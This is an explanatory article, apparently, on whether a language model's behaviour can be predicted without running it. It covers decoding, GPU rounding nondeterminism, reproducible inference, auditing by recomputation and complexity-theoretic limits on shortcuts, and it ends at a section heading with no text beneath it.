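# Can the behaviour of a trained language model be predicted without running it?

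## What a language model computes, and what it means to predict it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots and coding agents produce their replies by repeating this calculation many times. The result depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights (the model is mentioned in a standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, by Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

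Predicting the output of such a program without running it matters in practice as well as in theory. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will ever give out dangerous instructions cannot try every prompt a user might type. The model's fixed weights and the known procedure for using them should be enough to predict its output, and for some models both are public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released models with 7 and 32 billion weights, together with the training data and intermediate versions saved during training.

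Researchers can read every weight of a language model and record what every component does on a given prompt, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* suggests that anyone would struggle to work out from this how the model will answer a new prompt. This is still largely true in late 2026. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce the outputs they do. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who says that developers grow these systems more than they design their behaviour. The companies find out what a model does by giving it a task and observing how it responds.

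The arithmetic is known, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can calculate what a model will do with a given prompt, but that calculation takes the same steps as running the model. The question is therefore whether another method can predict the model's behaviour with less computation, earlier, or for many prompts at once, and how good its predictions are.

### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might break up into "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it, usually between 30,000 and 250,000 entries.

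A forward pass is one calculation through the whole model that turns a text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The layer then puts each vector through a small network of multiplications and simple non-linear functions. The weights determine the starting vectors, how much information is mixed in from each earlier token, and what the small networks do.

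By the top of the stack the model has compressed the text into a single vector, typically of some thousands of numbers, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. The program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum is that token's logit, its raw score. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities the program applies a formula whose name is softmax:

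probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

A prompt does not change the model's weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the layers) differ from one prompt to the next.

### From scores to text

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and ignore all but three possible next tokens.

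| Next token | Logit | e^(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| sofa | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| roof | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The middle column adds up to about 11.21, and dividing each of its entries by that total gives the probabilities in the last column. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them.

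The forward pass ends with a probability for every token. Picking a token from these probabilities is a separate step, called decoding, which whoever runs the model can set up in different ways. For this reason, Aboulalaâ objects to the common phrase about predicting the "next best word".

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so in the example it gives "mat" every time. Token sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. "Mat" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.66, "sofa" the stretch from 0.66 to 0.90 and "roof" the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.71 gives "sofa". A thousand throws will give roughly 660 mats, 240 sofas and 100 roofs, but the weights carry no information about where any one dart will land.

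Temperature is a setting that moves between these two. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "mat" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it drops to 0.50. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

These steps produce one token. To get a whole reply, the program adds the token to the end of the text, runs another forward pass on the longer text, and repeats this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the loop with "So long and thanks for". The most likely next words are "all", at 0.44, and "the", at 0.33. If the draw gives "all", the next pass works on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. If the draw had given "the" first, every later pass would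 have worked on a different text, so one early token can change the rest of the reply. In the ordinary procedure, a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. Many recent models use the same loop to write a chain of thought, a long stretch of working before the final answer, so the answer may depend on thousands of earlier choices.

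Anyone predicting what a model will write therefore has to specify how it decodes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines the generation process by the weights and the decoding scheme together. With greedy decoding, the weights and the prompt determine the entire reply, apart from small numerical differences between machines. With token sampling, they determine only how probable each reply is, so the best possible prediction is a list of replies with their probabilities. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If the top token had a probability of 0.66 at every step, a sampled reply would match the greedy one for the first seven tokens about one time in 18, and for the first hundred about one time in 10^18.

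### Four questions about any prediction

People use the word "predict" for very different claims about models. It is also the usual word for what the model itself does with tokens, and to avoid the clash Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, write "forecasting" when they mean a claim about a model's behaviour. Four questions help to pin such a claim down:

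1. What does it predict?
2. Over which inputs?
3. How much of the model may the predictor run?
4. What score measures its accuracy, and what does it cost compared with running the model?

This section stays close to the framework in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal paper by Zhou, Casares and colleagues. In that framework, predictability depends on the task, the system, the outcome being predicted and the means available to the predictor.

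A prediction may give the exact text of a reply, or only a property of it, such as whether the answer is correct. It may also give a frequency, such as how often replies to medical questions recommend seeing a doctor, or guarantee that no input leads to a certain output. Some of these predictions are far harder to make than others. Zhou and colleagues observe that nobody can predict every action of a self-driving car on a journey, but a passenger only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely. Chang and Bergen describe a similar difference in language models, whose average scores on broad benchmarks are fairly consistent for a given size and architecture, but whose responses to specific inputs are not.

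Systems with the same average performance can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all have an overall performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can decide whether to get in. Another car's failures have no simple relationship to bends or fog, so its passenger has little information beyond the average.

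A frequency is defined only relative to a stated population of inputs, called the input distribution. A model might get 1% of school exam questions wrong and 30% of the questions that people post on a legal advice forum, so it has no single error rate. A guarantee over all inputs requires no choice of population, but testing cannot establish it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

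Definitions of prediction differ in how much of the model the predictor may run. The strictest allows no runs, so the predictor must work from the weights alone. A looser one allows a forward pass over the prompt but stops before the model writes anything. A still looser one lets the predictor watch the model answer other prompts. Levy and colleagues allow one complete run on the prompt in question. Their forecaster reads the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, then estimates how likely a fresh run is to give the same answer, without running the model again. This is still a forecast, since it concerns runs that have not happened, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the answer before the model has written one.

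A prediction of the exact text is scored by whether it matches the output. For probability forecasts, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The lowest expected error a forecaster can reach depends on how random the system is. The preprint of Zhou and colleagues' paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the bias and says 0.7 on every toss still has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which further study cannot reduce. For a fully deterministic system the error could in principle be zero, though the preprint adds that finding the perfect predictor is intractable in practice.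 A second copy of a greedily decoded language model would predict it perfectly, but running the copy takes as much computation as running the original. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor within a given budget can reach.

A score also needs a baseline. If a behaviour appears in one reply out of 1,000, a forecaster who always says "no" is right 99.9% of the time but never identifies a reply that contains it. Zhou and colleagues compare forecasts of AI agents' success in a competition involving simulated navigation tasks. A forecast that used only the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average improved the score to 0.176, and adding details of the individual task improved it to 0.148. Only the last improvement reflects knowledge of the particular case.

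Levy and colleagues' forecaster takes a single forward pass over text that already exists, whereas rerunning the model may mean generating thousands of new tokens, one after another. But to create the training data, they ran the model ten times on every prompt and, for one of their two tasks, ten more times on each altered version of the prompt. The forecaster saves computation overall only if people use it on enough new prompts to offset those runs.

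### Exact, statistical and empirical prediction

Predictions also differ in how they are justified. Working out which day of the week 1 March 2050 falls on gives an exact prediction, because the answer follows from the rules of the calendar and can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. Recalculating a greedy reply step by step also gives an exact prediction, as does a mathematical proof that a model never produces a certain output.

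A fruit buyer makes a statistical prediction when she takes 100 cherries at random from a crate, finds four bad ones and concludes that about 4% of the crate is bad. Probability theory tells her how far off that figure is likely to be, provided that the draw was random and the claim is about that crate. Random-input testing applies the same method to a language model, by running it on inputs drawn at random from the input distribution and averaging the results. Many papers also call this "sampling", which is easily confused with token sampling. If a behaviour appears on none of 1,000 random inputs, its rate in that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but this bound doesn't apply to any other distribution.

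An empirical prediction relies on a past pattern continuing. For example, a commuter may expect the bus to be late because it has been late on most wet Mondays, but a new timetable can make that prediction wrong without warning. Many predictors of AI behaviour are only partly empirical. Levy and colleagues' forecaster is empirical in that its patterns were learned from past runs, not derived from the model's weights. But random testing can measure its error on new prompts of the same kind. That measurement becomes unreliable when the kind of prompt changes.

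Forecasting what a training run will produce is a different problem from forecasting what a finished model will write, because the final weights do not exist yet and cannot be read or run. People make these forecasts using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of other runs, or using the start of the run itself. For example, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast a training run from its settings, its code and the first part of its training curve.

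## Recomputing an output exactly on another machine

The most direct way to predict what a language model will write is to run a second copy of it before the first produces any output.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, according to a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because most of the work is multiplying a weight by an activation and adding the product to a running total. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need over 4,400 years for one token and about 2.2 million years for a reply of 500 tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) bases such estimates on a server processor with a peak speed of 27 trillion operations a second. One such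 processor could in principle do the arithmetic for one token in about five milliseconds.

Cankaya also gives two adjustments that the rule needs. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token (a design called mixture of experts), so only those weights count. The rule also leaves out part of attention, the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens. This part grows with the length of the text. In a model whose vectors have 8,000 entries, it takes as much computation as the small networks in the layers once the text reaches roughly 24,000 tokens.

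### Why two copies can disagree

Even with greedy decoding, two copies of a model often write different text, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and then 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8 and then 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

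Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result in this example. Horace He describes a more extreme case in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A program added eight numbers that should cancel out to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

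Most of the numbers inside a language model are sums of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many small cores, and the way it divides the work determines the order of the additions. The way the work is divided depends on the type of GPU, the software version and how many requests the machine is handling. A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and combine the subtotals at the end. The number of other people using a service can therefore change the rounding in the calculations that produce each user's reply.

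Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason why nearly all public services give varying answers at temperature 0. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time, which counts against the earlier common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. In Cankaya's tests on whole models, repeated runs also matched exactly when the GPU type, the software, the number format, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size all stayed the same. The number of other requests in the batch made a difference, but their content never did.

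In some cases, even repeated runs on one machine differ. Cankaya found this in some compressed models, which use a routine in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a rerun on the same machine that matched exactly at only 30% of positions in the text. The cause was one vendor's attention routine, and with that routine turned off, every position matched. Anyone who relies on a copy should therefore first check that repeated runs on the same machine match.

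### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error normally changes a logit slightly without changing which token ranks first. It can change the top token when two tokens are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another hardware setup, the same model on the same text gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word, and the two texts diverged from there.

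In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how common such near-ties are. They measured the gap between the logits of the top token and the runner-up at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1. If there were only two possible tokens, a gap of 0.1 would mean probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%.

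Moving an ordinary BF16 model from one GPU type to another changed the lead by a median of 0.063, which is enough to estimate roughly how often texts diverge. For small x, the share of leads below x is about 0.1 times x (the factor ranged from 0.06 to 0.17). Half of the changes shrink the lead, and these flip the token only if they are larger than the lead. The chance of a flip is therefore about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3% per token, and the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is about 95%. Cooper and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for 18 combinations of model, test and method, and their predicted divergence rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones.

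By the same calculation, extra precision reduces the number of flips but cannot eliminate them unless it makes the results exactly the same. An error ten times smaller causes about a tenth as many flips.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the next token, which concerned Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so predicting that text would have been right 7.8% of the time. The lab then replaced the model's routines with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

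Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of thought, was the least stable. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across configurations was about 9 percentage points, and that of its answer length on a given problem was about 9,200 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the figures were about 2 points and 120 tokens.

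On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's texts diverged somewhere, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. A copy on different hardware would therefore have predicted the model's average score quite well but its exact words poorly.

Even on a single GPU, changing the number format alone can change the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on six models and three benchmarks. Switching formats changed the text for between 49% and 100% of the prompts. For one Qwen model with 3 billion weights, it changed whether the answer was right on 19% of the school mathematics problems. The format can easily change by accident, because the software that runs a downloaded model converts the weights to whichever format it has been set to use.

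Du and colleagues also tried a fix that needs little extra computation. Whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied, which happened at about 1% of steps, they redid the last multiplication in FP32. On one GPU type, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models it helped, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. Using FP32 in earlier layers as well lowered agreement, from 63% to 44% in one test.

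### Making the machines agree

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than keeping the whole model in 32 bits, and in their tests fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged. LayerCast makes the rounding errors smaller, but different GPUs still add numbers in different orders.

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions in a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that account for most of its arithmetic. The order depends only on the size of the matrices, not on which routine is fastest on the local machine. ReproFuse also avoids tensor cores, the GPU's fast circuits for matrix multiplication, because their internal rounding is undocumented and changes from one generation to the next. It uses a slower basic instruction instead, for which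 a public standard specifies every bit of the result. In seven test cases, the linear layers gave identical bits on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs.

The researchers then compared complete greedy replies from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks. The table shows the range across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Problems with different texts on different GPU types | Pairs of runs with different texts on one GPU |
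|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31–100% | 0–25% |
| LayerCast | 0–0.51% | 0% |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% | 0% |

ReproFuse does not cover attention, normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors) or the final choice of token, which still use routines that may differ between GPUs. The 0.08% in the table is a single mathematics problem. On the H100, the result of the first layer's attention step differed by about 0.00000006. The difference grew in later layers, and two tokens ended up exactly tied, but the final answer was still the same.

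The method guarantees less than that near-perfect score suggests. The A100 and L40S produced bit-identical leads at 98.4% of positions, but in comparisons with the H100 only 9.6% were bit-identical. The H100's texts matched mainly because the remaining differences were too small to change which token was chosen. Cooper and colleagues criticise LayerCast for the same weakness. A longer test would probably produce more mismatches.

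They also found a source of disagreement unrelated to rounding. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when a series of tests ran past midnight. This changed the results for up to 37.6% of the problems. An exact prediction requires the exact input, including parts the user never sees.

Making outputs reproducible used to slow models down considerably. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, batch-invariant routines lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Newer methods cause less delay. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines throughout a large commercial model, with what the developers call minimal overhead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the fast routines and held constant only the choices that depend on the batch. On models with up to 70 billion weights, each token took 1.04 to 1.17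 times as long as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two popular serving programs. *LLM-42* (2026) slows only the requests that need reproducibility. The server generates text at normal speed, checks it against a reproducible calculation and goes back if the two disagree.

These methods mostly make outputs repeatable within a single installation. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, guarantees identical bits only within a deployment, and treats each GPU type as a separate deployment.

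Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs, including their rounding and the quirks of their tensor cores, without changing anything on the original machine. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, its results for the small networks in the layers matched those of four GPU types exactly. In the attention step, all 71 million intermediate values matched at a length of 4,000 tokens. Repeating a calculation this way requires a record of the GPU type, the exact weights, the way the work was divided between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at every step. Even rounding errors are therefore predictable in the cases the program covers, which do not yet include mixture-of-experts models or other makers' chips.

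Randomly sampled replies can also be recomputed, because the "random" draws come from a generator that always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called its seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recomputed sampled replies with a shared seed and matched over 98% of the tokens without any special routines. They checked each token against the text the first machine had written, so one mismatch did not cause others later in the reply. Without the seed, a second copy of the model can give only the probabilities of each token.

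### One text or a distribution of texts

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that exact reproduction is the wrong goal. A language model, they say, defines a probability distribution over replies, and reducing it to one reproducible text hides what people most need to know. A safety test based on a single greedy reply per prompt will miss a dangerous reply that appears only occasionally under token sampling. They think a stable distribution of replies and a stable meaning should usually take priority over identical bits, although they accept that identical bits are very valuable for debugging, for regression tests (checks that an update has not broken anything) and for some audits.

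If a model gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000 samples, its greedy reply will almost certainly look harmless. People who use the model with token sampling need to know how often it gives harmful replies, and they can't learn that from one reply, even one recomputed exactly.

Frequencies are also easier to reproduce than texts. Yuan and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the competition problems over 64 sampled runs, and the standard deviation across six configurations was below 1 percentage point for every model. For the DeepSeek model it was about 0.4 points, compared with 9 points in the greedy test on twelve configurations.

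But reproducible arithmetic allows random sampling as well as greedy decoding. A tester can draw 1,000 replies with 1,000 different seeds, see how much they vary, and later replay the one that went wrong. Xin and colleagues replayed sampled text from a 70-billion-weight model in this way, and it matched bit for bit. The accidental variation at temperature 0 is also no substitute for the model's own distribution. The 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace came from rounding under different server loads, and the lab would probably have got a different split on a busier day. Joshi and colleagues therefore have a good argument against judging a model by one reply, but a much weaker one against making replies reproducible.

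One run of an exact copy is enough to predict a model's greedy reply, but estimating how often its replies have some property, such as containing a false medical claim, normally takes many runs.

### Whether running a copy counts as prediction

In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Brette argues that a model about as complex as the thing it describes is no more useful than the thing itself. Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth wrote in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. Brette compares this to a Lewis Carroll story in which mapmakers produce a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers complain that it would shut out the sunlight, so the people use the country as its own map.

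A second copy of a language model also predicts the reply to only one prompt at a time, takes as much work to run as the original, and doesn't show how the model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried. A company might run the copy on "How do I reset my password?" and predict the reply perfectly, but the reply to the same question with a typing error could still be different. Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording or order changed.

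The copy also doesn't help anyone understand the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton discusses a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton says that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but the 4,400 years a person would need for each token is too long by any standard.

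There is still a good case for calling the running of an exact copy prediction. Developers can run the copy today, in a closed test environment, on a prompt that the public system will receive tomorrow. They will know the answer in advance, and if it is harmful, nobody outside will have seen it. Astronomers also calculate eclipses, and this is called prediction. But they need very little time to calculate an eclipse that is decades away, while a copy of a language model on similar hardware takes as long as the original.

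The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much computation a predictor is allowed to use. Whether a faster method gives the same answer is a separate question.

Recomputation is well suited to audit and replay. Cooper and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law, where a firm may have to reproduce the exact response a model gave. The firm has a single, known prompt, so it doesn't matter that recomputing the response doesn't show how the model would respond to others. Customers may also want to check that a provider is running the model it advertises. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault at the AI company Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

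Checking a text is also faster than writing it, because the whole reply already exists and the auditor's machine can process all its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast. With their method, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits.

An auditor can recompute a random sample of outputs instead of all of them. Cankaya considers an international agreement on AI under which inspectors check a country's or company's records of what its computers have done. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k random ones is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 0.1% of the records false and 3,200 checked, the chance is 96%, regardless of the total number of records. For a model with 100 billion active weights and records of 6,000 tokens each, Cankaya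 estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for these checks in a day, and that imitating the GPU's rounding would need at least ten times as many.

*IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes another auditing system, treats proof of exact execution as infeasible because of numerical noise. Its auditor instead measures how far the logits differ over many requests, since a swapped or altered model produces a different pattern of differences from ordinary rounding. Cankaya's results suggest that the paper is too pessimistic about Nvidia hardware with complete records. The *IMMACULATE* method would still be useful where a provider keeps no such records.

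## Whether a long answer can be computed by a shortcut

Running a copy of a language model takes as long as running the original because the copy also writes every token in turn. Someone who needs only the last line of a 5,000-token reply would prefer a method that skips the earlier tokens. Some processes have such shortcuts. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result, instead of doing 999 additions.

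### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells are black or white, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule sets the next colour for each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules.

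Some cellular automata have obvious shortcuts. If a rule starts from one black cell and adds another on each side at every step, the row after a million steps has 2,000,001 black cells, and we can work this out without computing the earlier rows. Rule 30 is just as short to state, but nobody has found a quick way to compute its millionth row. Wolfram points out that one can always construct some formula for the outcome, so a formula counts as a shortcut only if it is simple and easy to evaluate.

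Wolfram conjectured that most processes have no shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to make this idea precise. They call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for every n, also produces data along the way that yield each earlier state with very little extra work. They argue that requiring programs to pass through exactly the same states as the process would be too strict, because a program that passed through slightly altered states and corrected only the last one would not be taking a shortcut. They prove that, for an irreducible process, no program can be faster than step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

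They did not prove that any actual process meets the definition, and list this as an open problem. Their candidates included Rule 30 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 were a poor choice because they can be computed by a shortcut. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, notes that one can compute a power of 3 by squaring a smaller one, which skips most of the powers in between. The same works for 2, since squaring 2^500 gives 2^1000. A process can therefore seem irreducible only because nobody has found the shortcut yet.

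None of this is a theorem about language models. Dean Ball applies irreducibility to neural networks in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, but as an intuition, and he still expects engineers to make the networks fairly predictable. The definition of irreducibility also covers only infinite series of increasingly long computations. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for a single finite output is always the one that simply prints it. We therefore cannot use irreducibility to show that any particular reply is hard to predict.

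### Why a general shallow shortcut is unlikely

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, gives a firmer argument. It distinguishes total work from depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and lists the moves. One person can follow the list in 1,000 successive steps. A team can finish sooner by merging consecutive moves in pairs, which leaves 500 combined moves, then 250, and eventually one after 10 rounds. The team still performs 999 mergers, so the total work is about the same, but the depth, meaning the number of steps that must happen one after another, falls from 1,000 to 10. A list twice as long would need one more round.

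A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve it with a fixed depth, however long the input. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Multiplying two numbers is in TC0. Following the cups is probably not in TC0, according to a conjecture that *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes as widely held.

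Nearly all language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers that each process all the tokens of a text in parallel. A single forward pass therefore lies in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. A longer text makes the combined circuit wider but no deeper. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

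A chain of thought adds depth, because the model reads each token back in before it writes the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step the machine takes. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find which symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

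If the chain of thought can be as long as some fixed power of the prompt's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Suppose a TC0 shortcut could take any transformer's prompt and give its final answer without the chain of thought. For any problem in P, some transformer reaches the answer by writing a long chain, and the shortcut would give the same answer at a fixed depth. Every problem in P would then be in TC0, so the two classes would be equal.

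Almost nobody expects such a shortcut to exist, but nobody has ruled one out, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. That result is about circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't separate TC0 from P.

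The theorem also concerns what transformers could do with ideal weights. Merrill and Sabharwal designed the weights by hand and slightly modified the standard architecture. Their proof does not show whether training ever produces such weights.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out shallow shortcuts, but a predictor could still save a lot of computation. If a transformer with 70 billion weights simulates a Turing machine, it uses about 140 billion operations for each trivial step. A few lines of ordinary code would take the same steps in the same order with billions of times fewer operations. Nobody knows how much of a trained model's computation one could replace in this way.

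*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) notes that a shallow network can often compute the same function as a deep one if it is exponentially larger. An extreme case is a table of every possible prompt with its answer, which no computer could store.

The argument is also about the worst case. Liu and colleagues compare easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, with hard ones, where each square depends on others. A shallow method may handle most of the cases people meet, or give a good enough approximation, even if no shallow method solves the problem in general. Zwirn mentions a similar finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who showed that some automata with no apparent shortcut have predictable large-scale features.

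*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested how much three models with 7 to 32 billion weights depend on their chains of thought. The models answered each question twice with greedy decoding, once almost immediately and once after up to 2,048 tokens of working. The working raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 5 points on two sets of mostly factual questions. In mathematics, the accuracy of the immediate answers fell steadily as the problems required more successive steps, while accuracy with working hardly changed.

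For the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answers given without working predict answers given with working well on school science questions but badly on school mathematics. On 800 science questions, the model scored 90.5% both with and without working. It got 39 questions right only without working and another 39 only with it, so both answers were right, and therefore identical, on about 86% of the questions. On mathematics it scored 23% without working and 91% with it, so the two answers could have matched on at most 32% of the problems. Kurtulush points out that the models may have seen some of the science questions during training, which would make those questions look easier than they are.

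Kurtulush also calculated how long a prompt must be before a proven limit on what a single forward pass can compute applies to these models. The proof needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes, but the shortest prompt it covers has about 10^(10^34) tokens. The limit therefore can't explain the results on ordinary prompts, although the measured pattern fits the general idea that long chains of dependent steps need depth.

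### A language model as a universal computer

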